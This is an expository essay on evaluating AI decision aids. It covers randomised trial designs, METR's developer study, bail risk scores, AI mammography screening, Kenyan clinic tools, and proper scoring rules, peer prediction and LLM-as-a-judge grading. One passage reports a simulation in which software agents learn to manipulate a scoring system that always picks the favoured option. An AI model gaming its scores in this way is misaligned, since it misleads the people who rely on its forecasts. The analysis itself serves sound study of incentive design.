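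Randomising by case gives a biased estimate of the global effect when nurses' response to advice depends on how much they have seen, because every nurse sees advice on only some cases. Suppose a tool chooses correctly between two options 80% of the time, and its advice at first makes nurses agree with it 10 percentage points more often. That increase would grow to 30 points if nurses saw advice on every case, but only to 20 if they saw it on half. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simplified models, the gain in right decisions is the increase in agreement multiplied by 0.6, the difference between how often the tool is right and how often it is wrong. The trial would therefore show a gain of 12 points, when full use would produce 18. If repeated errors instead led nurses to ignore a generally good tool, the trial would overestimate the gain.

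To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always have advice, some never do, and others start or stop at random times. But the trial needs many participants. In their simulations of growing trust, it needed about 175 to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising by case when past use had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when that effect was weak. A single hospital could instead randomise by nurse and compare early with late results, though it could not separate habituation from other changes over time.

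Researchers seldom look for these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, using an AI tool to search the literature and checking its data by hand. Only 51 of the trials examined how the effect changed with repeated exposure or whether it persisted after the advice stopped. About three-quarters took place in laboratories or used written scenarios instead of real decisions.

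### METR's late-2025 experiment

Random assignment cannot correct for cases that never enter the experiment. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up to its trial of experienced developers, with 10 of the original participants and 47 new ones. The developers again chose the tasks, more than 800 in all, and METR again decided at random which ones they could do with AI.

METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a plausible range from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimates a reduction of 4%, with a range from 15% less time to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours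 with AI and 20 hours without it.

In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours each with it. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the experiment will correctly show no saving on the remaining eight.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. Analysing tasks by original assignment does not solve this problem, because an unfinished task has no completion time. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the average time without AI would be too short and AI would look less useful than it was.

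METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made selection worse, though METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more. Some developers worked on other tasks while AI agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others did different kinds of work with AI, or produced code of different quality, which a comparison of times would not show.

METR believes the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, but has only weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Its author chose assumptions that favoured AI, to explore how much selection could matter, and does not present this estimate as a best guess.

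The alternatives METR is considering all have drawbacks. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Assigning fixed tasks would prevent people from withholding some, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work. Randomising by developer would reduce the selection of tasks, but people who rely on AI would be even less willing to risk months without it, and the results would be less precise. METR also plans to study records of everyday AI use, improve its questionnaires and test AI agents directly.

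A hospital has an advantage here because the nurse doesn't choose which patients arrive. The hospital can enter every patient in the trial automatically at registration and take the outcome from the register, so the nurse can't withhold a case or leave one without a result.

### A risk score at bail hearings

Judges also face selective labels. After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require a cash deposit first. If the officer requires cash, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released on a signed promise.

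*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score. It uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and another formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The court numbered cases in order, and officers saw the score and recommendation only when the number was even. Prosecutors could not exploit the numbering, because only the clerk knew which number was next.

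*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), explains how such a trial can compare mistakes even though some of them are invisible. A visible mistake is to release someone on a promise who then commits a crime. An invisible one is to demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Interim data on 1,891 people in the Imai paper show how the method works:

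| Decision and result | Score hidden (943 people) | Score shown (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed promise, new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Signed promise, no new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

Let h be the share of people who would commit no new crime if released on a promise. Nobody knows h, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The share who faced cash bail needlessly is h minus the share in the second row, so the difference between the groups is

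(h − 53.06) − (h − 52.39) = −0.67 percentage points

The unknown h cancels out. Visible mistakes fell by 1.07 points, so total mistakes fell by about 1.74 points. The drop could easily be chance, since the raw counts are compatible with anything from about 9 points fewer mistakes to more than 5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant improvement. Officers' decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't, so a court that judged the tool by agreement would have reported a success.

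The method requires the advice to affect people only through the decision. In the hospital, a nurse who sees a high risk score might still send the patient home but give better safety instructions. The patient's outcome would then depend on the score even though the decision had not changed, and the unknown share would no longer cancel out.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the officers had always followed the recommendations. They could only calculate upper and lower limits, because officers had often decided otherwise. The recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the officers' own decisions.

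In their final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (January 2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues found that officers' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations, but this had no clear effect on crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it.

They tentatively suggest two explanations. The score may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County. Bail itself may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently because of it. If so, even a perfect prediction could have done little. The method of counting mistakes would not reveal this, because it treats cash bail as correct for someone who would offend, even if the person offends anyway.

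Contamination is another possibility, because the same officers saw the score in some hearings and not in others. Imai and colleagues tested for it and found none, though their test may have been too weak to detect it. Other research on courts has not found large effects either. Dyevre (2026) reviews the evidence in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

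### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and most low-risk images went to one radiologist. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the researchers assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis.

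In early results, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily better for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness, and finding these leads only to unnecessary treatment.

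Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the main result in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. A radiologist can lower this number by labelling more women's images as suspicious only if some of those women have a cancer that would have appeared later. The figures below combine the screening results with The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

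| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that the rate would not be much higher with AI, and even an 18% increase was within the limit they had chosen beforehand. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work without a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces missed cancers.

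The statistically significant rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers. With AI finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and would have appeared even if all the extra cancers were harmless.

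With AI advice, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Radiologists might otherwise have found the remaining extra cancers at a later screening, in which case the women were treated earlier. The position paper takes this hopeful view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But small cancers can also be harmless, so cancer rates in later screening rounds will be more informative.

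### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert. In July 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues from the two organisations reported the first large study, which covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool.

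Independent doctors graded the records of more than 5,000 of these visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. In a survey, all the clinicians with the tool who responded said it had improved the quality of their care. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

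The grades and the patients' reports are compatible, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Even a real reduction in errors may barely change how many feel better a week later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% in the share who don't feel better, a trial would need results from about 24,000 patients per group, and more if it randomised by clinician.

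The grades may also overstate the benefit. The graders read the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to complete those notes. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, meaning errors in the questions a clinician asks about symptoms and past illness. A clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would have seemed to improve. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which could mean they had learned to practice better medicine or just how to write notes that avoid alerts.

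The Swedish researchers used an outcome that did not depend on the radiologists' records, but they had to wait two years for it. The Kenyan study produced results within months by relying on notes that the tool had influenced. These results are good evidence that clinicians changed what they did or recorded, but much weaker evidence that patients recovered better. Penda and PATH, a health non-profit, followed the study with a randomised trial designed to measure the effects on patients.

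### Fixing outcomes in advance

Each of these studies measured several outcomes, so anyone who chose among them afterwards could usually find a success. If an AI tool has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level will still give a significant result one time in twenty. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers therefore publicly register a main outcome before a trial.

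Registration works only if somebody compares the published results with the register. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in late 2015. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes that researchers had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. Researchers also added about five new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

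Some journal editors objected that register entries can be incomplete and that researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome. COMPare accepted changes that a paper disclosed and counted only the undisclosed ones. Its figures don't show that researchers switched outcomes to get better results.

An earlier study provides some evidence of that. An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the original protocols of 102 Danish trials with the published papers and found that 62% of the trials had added, dropped or changed at least one main outcome. Researchers were more likely to report an outcome fully if it was statistically significant, with odds about 2.4 times as high for benefits and 4.7 times as high for harms.

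According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the MASAI protocol set out three separate analyses. The first, on about 80,000 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers presented this only as evidence that detection had not fallen. These early figures could easily have become the main result, but the researchers had already named interval cancers as the main outcome, so readers knew that result was still to come.

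Before it sees any results, a hospital testing an intake tool should write down how it will judge the tool. In the nurse's case, it could plan to measure serious harm within 30 days among everyone who registers, along with beds used, take both figures from a named register, and analyse them by original assignment. The hospital should also state how large an effect would justify keeping the tool and how it will handle missing records. Someone outside the project should hold a dated copy of the plan.

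The nurses also need to know how the hospital will weigh the outcomes. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI or other predictions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, including how the researchers would score it. If a hospital counts a missed illness as ten times worse than a needless admission but never says so, a nurse who treats them as equally bad may score poorly despite judging every patient's risk correctly.

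## Scoring forecasts and recommendations

A nurse who knows how the hospital weighs a missed illness against a needless admission can decide well whether to admit a patient, but the decision alone doesn't show how ill the nurse thought the patient was. The hospital can instead ask the nurse or an AI tool for a probability, such as a 20% chance that the patient will come back within seven days. Someone then has to score these forecasts, and some formulas that look reasonable reward people for reporting probabilities they don't believe.

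### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known formula in 1950. Let q be the forecast probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(q − y)²

This score is a loss, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.04 if the patient does not return and 0.64 if the patient does.

Suppose the nurse believes that the chance of a return is p but reports q. The nurse's expected score is

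p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The nurse's report doesn't affect the p(1 − p) part of the expected loss. The rest is the squared difference between the report and the nurse's belief, p, so reporting p gives the lowest expected loss. If the nurse believes the probability is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.16 for an honest report of 0.2, 0.20 for a report of 0 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5.

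The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than an honest one. Under a strictly proper rule, every other forecast has a worse expected score. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that paying a forecaster $5 whatever happens is proper. Such a payment gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

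The absolute difference between q and y isn't a proper score. A nurse who believes the chance is 0.2 would expect a loss of 0.2 + 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 0. The nurse would do best to forecast 0 for every risk below 50% and 1 for every risk above it.

The many strictly proper rules share a shape, which *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) uses to extend the theory. If the score is written as a reward, so that higher is better, an honest forecaster's expected reward plotted against p is a curve that sags in the middle. Each report fixes one reward if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected reward is a straight line. That line touches the curve where belief and report agree and lies below it everywhere else.

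A form that offers only steps of 10% does not undo this. Frongillo and Kash (2012) note in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that forecasters with more precise beliefs will pick a nearby step.

### Scoring changes to the AI's forecast

Raw Brier scores favour people with easy cases. A nurse who knows each patient's true risk still expects a loss of about 0.05 on patients with a 5% risk and 0.25 on patients with a 50% risk. A nurse judged on average loss could therefore lower it by steering uncertain patients to a colleague.

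The hospital can reduce this problem by subtracting the nurse's loss from the AI tool's loss on the same patient. If the tool makes its forecast first, the nurse can't change its score, so honesty remains the best policy. When the tool says r and the nurse believes p, the nurse's expected gain from an honest report is

(p − r)²

If the tool's forecast is 0.2 and the nurse believes 0.5, the nurse expects to gain 0.09. If they agree, the nurse expects no gain, and expects a loss from changing the number for show. Unlike a bonus for agreement or a quota of overrides, this score rewards the nurse only for information the tool did not have.

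Some prediction markets also pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues warn that people who can forecast twice may do better by misleading the others first and correcting the error later. The hospital can avoid this by accepting only one forecast per nurse for each patient.

### When the forecast decides what happens

So far, the forecast has not affected what is observed. Suppose instead that a hospital has two follow-up plans, A and B, for a group of patients and asks a consultant how likely each is to succeed. The hospital uses the plan with the higher forecast and applies the Brier score only to that forecast, because nobody can see how the patients would have done on the other plan.

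The consultant believes that A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. If the consultant advises honestly, the hospital uses A, and the consultant's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the consultant claims that A is hopeless, the hospital uses B, and the expected loss on an honest forecast for B is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The consultant scores better by sending patients to a plan that usually fails, because its failure is easy to predict. Nobody can detect the lie from the records, because the hospital never tried A.

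In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can be strictly proper if the decision-maker always picks one option on the basis of the forecasts. The consultant could say 0.2 instead of 0.1 for B, and the hospital would still choose A. No later result depends on B's forecast, so no score can make the true number the single best one to report.

They also found a rule that achieves something weaker. In its simplest form, it gives the expert one point if the chosen plan succeeds and subtracts the Brier loss:

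y − (q − y)²

An honest consultant expects a score of p² from this rule, which is 0.36 if the hospital uses A and 0.01 if it uses B. The consultant now has a reason to steer the hospital to the better plan and to forecast its success accurately. The forecast for the other plan can still be wrong, as long as it is too low to change the decision. A hospital that only wants to choose well may accept this, but the forecasts for rejected plans would be no use for research.

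The rule fails when several experts take turns and each is rewarded only for improving on the previous forecast. The point for success is then in both forecasts' scores and cancels out. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems likelier to make a profit. The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only one-third. If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company invests in wind, and the reward is zero because the expert left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert reports one-third for solar but falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the expert is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast.

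### Giving every option a chance

Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper rule does exist if the decision-maker always has some chance of choosing every option. The usual construction divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) gives the formula.

Suppose the hospital uses the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. With honest forecasts, the consultant's expected loss is

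0.95 × (0.24 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.33

The probabilities cancel, so the loss from an honest forecast would still be 0.33 if the hospital favoured B. The consultant gains nothing by steering the decision, and a false forecast adds to the loss. The table shows that random choice does not achieve this without the division.

| Consultant's forecasts | Favoured plan | Hospital always uses the favourite | 95% and 5%, ordinary score | 95% and 5%, divided score |
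|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.1 (honest) | A | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| A 0, B 0.1 (false) | B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Honesty has two drawbacks here. The first is that fewer patients are treated successfully. The hospital expects 575 successes per 1,000 instead of 600, because it knowingly gives 5% of patients the worse plan. Chen and colleagues describe this as the method's basic limitation, because the decision-maker learns which option is best but cannot always take it. No ethics committee would approve this for a plan with a 10% chance of success. If the two plans had 60% and 55% chances of success, random choice would reduce successes by only 2.5 per 1,000, and might be acceptable as a way to learn more about both.

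The second drawback is the risk to the consultant. When the hospital uses B, it multiplies the score by 20. In the rare event that B then succeeds, the consultant's loss is 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, about 50 times the expected loss. The divided score varies more than 11 times as much as the ordinary score would if the hospital always used A. A cautious consultant would want extra pay to accept this risk. Reducing the chance of using B would spare more patients but increase the multiplier.

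The hospital must also keep to the random draw. If managers overrule it whenever it picks the worse plan, the consultant faces the original incentives again. Managers can safely exclude dangerous options before the draw, as long as they don't use the consultant's forecasts to do so.

Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the method with software agents that each held part of the information about two options and learned by trial and error from their scores. With random choice and divided scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the system always chose the favourite, they learned to manipulate it, although the decisions were often still good. The simulation suggests that software trained on its own scores could discover the manipulation without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how people would respond.

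### Scoring the recommendation itself

A hospital that only needs to know which plan to use can ask for a recommendation without probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker can then reward a single expert for naming the best option, without having to choose at random. The simplest way is to give the expert a share of the result. At £100 per success, the consultant expects £60 from recommending A and £10 from recommending B. But these payments would be a poor measure of the advice, because a consultant with healthier patients would earn more for the same recommendation.

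For some decisions, the hospital can observe everything it needs to score a recommendation, whichever option it takes. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes scoring a recommendation in these cases by the value that following it would have produced, whether or not anyone did. Suppose an adviser recommends each afternoon whether to call in extra staff for the night. Extra staff cost £1,000, and a busy night without them costs the hospital £5,000. If the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance of a busy night, the expected cost is £1,000 with extra staff and £1,500 without. An adviser scored on these costs gets the best expected score by recommending extra staff whenever they think the chance of a busy night is above 20%.

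This works because staffing does not affect how many patients arrive, and the hospital counts them either way. Because of selective labels, the hospital could not score the intake nurse's admissions this way without randomisation or a good substitute for the missing results.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

The consultant in these examples cares only about the score, but many advisers also prefer a particular decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so may prefer that the mayor choose the hall.

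Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the booking is worth 0.2 points to the forecaster, who believes the chance is 30%. Forecasting 41% instead adds only 0.11² ≈ 0.012 to the expected Brier loss and secures the booking, so the forecaster will exaggerate.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which sets the payment so that the payment plus the forecaster's private benefit equals a proper score. The mayor could deduct 0.2 points when the ceremony is in the hall, or add 0.2 points when it is in the park. Either way, the forecaster no longer has a reason to prefer one venue, and the mayor can always follow the forecast.

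The mayor has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. Even a small error matters, because the Brier score penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. If the mayor underestimates the benefit by 0.01, a forecaster whose belief is close to the threshold may still shift the forecast by up to 0.1, since 0.1² = 0.01. Multiplying the Brier score by 100 would reduce that maximum shift to 0.01, but would also multiply the payments. A hospital could use the same approach with a supplier whose tool recommends the supplier's own services, though it would probably have to guess how much each sale was worth to the supplier.

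### Forecasters who can change the event

A project manager who gives a new computer system a 50% chance of launching on time expects a Brier loss of 0.25. The manager could reduce that loss to zero by changing the forecast to 0% and then causing a delay. The Brier score rewards confident forecasts of either outcome if they prove correct, so a forecaster who can affect the event has a reason to make it more predictable.

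In 2009, Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo described scoring rules that give forecasters no reason to harm the person who asked for the forecast. Under these rules, an honest forecaster's expected reward must rise whenever the expected outcome improves for that person. Othman and Sandholm's simple rule has this property when the event is a success, because the expected reward, p², increases with the probability of success, p. A manager who is sure of failure expects a reward of 0, one with an even chance of success expects 0.25, and one who makes success certain gets 1.

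This protection becomes expensive with a large group, because each person who could sabotage the launch needs a reward for its success, including those who contributed nothing to it. Shi and colleagues show that in the worst case the cost grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

The event also has to be the outcome the hospital cares about. If the intake nurse earns a point whenever a patient doesn't return, the nurse can earn points by discouraging sick patients from coming back. A forecaster might also tamper with the record of the event, as somebody apparently did with the Paris thermometer.

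### Settlement factorization

Advice can influence its own score less dramatically. An adviser's report may persuade the reviewer who later judges whether the advice worked, or may define success in terms that suit the adviser. Della Penna's paper, which appeared in July 2026, uses the term "settlement factorization" for a design that prevents this. The advice may influence the decision, but it must have no separate route into the result used to score the adviser. A hospital could apply the design in four steps:

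1. Before anyone acts, put each adviser's forecasts, recommendations and evidence on a standard form.
2. Record the decision, which may draw on everybody's advice.
3. For each adviser, take the result from a source that the adviser's own report cannot alter once the decision has been made.
4. Write the explanation from the recorded decision and evidence, so that a persuasive account can't change the score.

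Scoring is not independent if the scorer reads the adviser's report, or a summary based on it, even when someone else makes the decision.

The paper also calculates how much influence honest advice can survive. Let ε be the most by which the probability of any recorded result can differ from what an uninfluenced source would give, and let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment. The advantage of honest advice over a lie then shrinks by at most

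2Lε

The factor of 2 arises because the record can move against the honest report and in favour of the false one. Suppose payments run from £0 to £100, an honest report earns £10 more than the best false one, and an adviser can sway the recorded result by 3 percentage points. That could reduce the honest report's advantage by £6, so it still earns more. At 5 points the reduction could be £10, and the honest report is no longer guaranteed to earn more.

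Multiplying every payment by ten would not help, because the advantage of honesty and the possible loss would both grow tenfold. Larger payments can outweigh a fixed outside interest, like the forecaster's stake in the banquet hall, but not influence over the score itself. More independent checking would reduce that influence. If the hospital took the result for a random 40% of cases from a source the adviser could not affect, it would fall from 5 points to 3.

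The formula gives the worst case, and some scores are less vulnerable to this influence. If an adviser believes a result has an even chance, but can raise the probability that it is recorded to 60% by forecasting 60%, doing so reduces the expected Brier loss only from 0.25 to 0.24. Under a rule that gives one point for calling the result correctly, the same influence raises the expected score by 0.1.

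These results were proved mathematically rather than observed in the field, and the design preserves an incentive for honesty only if the scoring rule has already created one. A hospital would also struggle to measure ε. Della Penna argues that outside tests can't rule out a small influence when there are many possible results, so the guarantee has to come from how the hospital builds the process. The formula is more useful for working out which change would help than for calculating an exact risk.

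### Peer prediction

Sometimes there is no outcome to score against. A hospital judging whether an admission was justified, for example, may have only its reviewers' opinions. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method they called peer prediction, which scores each opinion by how well it predicts another person's.

Suppose half of all admissions were justified, and that careful reviewers judge each file correctly 80% of the time, making their errors independently. If one reviewer finds an admission justified, the chance that a second will agree is

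0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The hospital turns the first reviewer's verdict into a forecast of the second's and scores it with the Brier score. A verdict of "justified" becomes a 0.68 probability that the second reviewer will also say "justified", and a verdict of "not justified" becomes a 0.32 probability that the second will say "justified". A reviewer who found the admission justified expects a loss of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for saying the opposite. Reviewers therefore do best by reporting honestly, provided the other reviewer does too.

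The method requires the hospital to know how common justified admissions are and how accurate its reviewers are, and the reviewers have to believe the same figures. A more serious weakness is that the reviewers can do better without reading the files, because if both call every admission justified, each has a loss of only 0.10.

Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in 2014 with people who played a repeated online game for money. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. When their pay did not depend on other players' reports, most players told the truth. A fixed fee may therefore be better than peer prediction when honest reporting takes reviewers little effort.

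Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a partial solution in 2013, which requires each reviewer to judge several similar cases. Two reviewers' score is how often they agree on the same file minus how often their verdicts match on different files. Honest reviewers agree on 68% of shared files and match on 50% of different ones, so they score 18 points. Reviewers who call everything justified match 100% of the time on both, so they score zero.

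What each reviewer is compared with also matters as the group grows. According to Della Penna, if reviewers' pay depends on a shared verdict they all helped set, each reviewer's incentive to report honestly shrinks rapidly as their information overlaps more. Comparing each reviewer only with the others avoids this.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the hospital to know in advance how common each answer is. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Its score is

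ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a type of average of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose a hospital asks nurses whether they have ever accepted an AI recommendation without reading the patient's notes. If 30% say yes and the predicted share was 20%, each yes scores ln(1.5) = 0.41. The other 70% say no, against a predicted 80%, so each no scores ln(0.875) = −0.13. Nurses can't know these scores in advance, but people tend to treat their own experience as evidence about others. A nurse who has skipped the notes will probably think the habit is more common than colleagues think it is, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. In Prelec's model, each person therefore does best by answering truthfully if everybody else does.

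The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same general beliefs and differ only in what they have experienced. Like peer prediction, the method also has equilibria in which people don't tell the truth. It rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a group of developers who all wrongly believed that AI had made them faster could say so honestly and score well.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in 2012 to ask more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. They told some respondents that truthful answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. In that group, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the others, and 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6%. People rarely confess to things they haven't done, so the higher figures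 are probably closer to the truth. But few respondents are likely to have worked through the formula, so the difference may have come largely from being told that honesty would be rewarded. People might also learn to game the method if an organisation used it repeatedly.

### Reviewers who copy the same AI

Peer prediction depends on reviewers reaching their verdicts separately. If two of them paste each file into the same AI system and report its answer, they will agree on every file without contributing any judgement of their own. Many people now have such a tool open while doing paid judgement tasks. In a small 2023 study, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a summarising task.

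Copying also defeats Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction, because an AI gives different answers for different files. In the table, the AI calls half of the admissions justified. The last column uses only files on which the AI gave the same verdict, and is calculated for an AI that is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the reviewers.

| What both reviewers do | Agree on the same file | Match on different files | Score | Score among files with the same AI verdict |
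|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read each file | 68% | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Call everything justified | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the AI | 100% | 50% | 50 | 0 |

The ordinary score is almost three times as high for copying the AI as for careful reading. Copiers would score just as high if the AI's verdict depended only on whether the file number was odd or even. But among files where the AI said "justified", copiers always give identical answers, so they agree no more often on a shared file than on different ones. Careful readers still score 12 points because they notice things the AI missed.

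Yichi Zhang and colleagues developed a method based on this idea in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated crowdsourcing data without ground truth* (2025). It measures how far workers' answers agree beyond what AI-generated answers can explain. The researchers proved that it works under certain conditions and found that it detected low-effort cheating well in real crowdsourcing data. The method relies on the organisation having answers similar to those the workers copied, so if two reviewers privately used a different tool, their agreement could still look like independent insight.

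Yuxuan Lu and colleagues (2024) extended peer prediction to written reviews. They used a language model to estimate how much one review helps to predict another, and in one version they first discounted anything that a summary of the work would already reveal. On reviews from a machine-learning conference, human-written reviews scored higher on average than those by GPT-4, which scored higher than those by the weaker GPT-3.5. Discounting the summary penalised the AI-written reviews more heavily. A difference in averages is useful for comparing groups of reviewers, but would be weak evidence for accusing any one reviewer.

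Scores of this kind measure what a reviewer adds to the AI, not whether the reviewer is right. A reviewer who reads every file carefully and reaches the AI's verdict each time will score zero, the same as one who just copies the AI. To tell them apart, the hospital could mix in some files that a panel has already decided and that the AI is known to get wrong. Unlike a reviewer who copies every verdict, a careful one should catch some of those errors.

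## Using an AI system as the scorer

Careful reviewers are slow and expensive, and some of them will ask an AI system for the answer anyway. A hospital might instead make an AI system the official assessor, to read each file and pass or fail the nurse's decision. AI developers already grade much of their models' work this way, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). So most of the evidence on AI graders comes from essays, exam answers and chatbot replies, not medical decisions.

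### Cost, volume and consistency

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several AI graders make about 5,000 judgements on work that people had already graded. The most expensive of the three low-priced language models in their main test cost about $20 for the whole set, or less than half a cent per judgement. A specialised grader that returns probabilities without explanations did the same work for about six cents in 29 seconds. At these prices a hospital could grade every decision instead of a sample, and compare small wards that a few human reviewers would never reach.

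An AI grader also applies the same instructions to every file and doesn't get tired. But it may grade the same file differently the second time, and even if its grades are consistent, it may be making the same mistake every time.

### Preference for familiar, long or polished text

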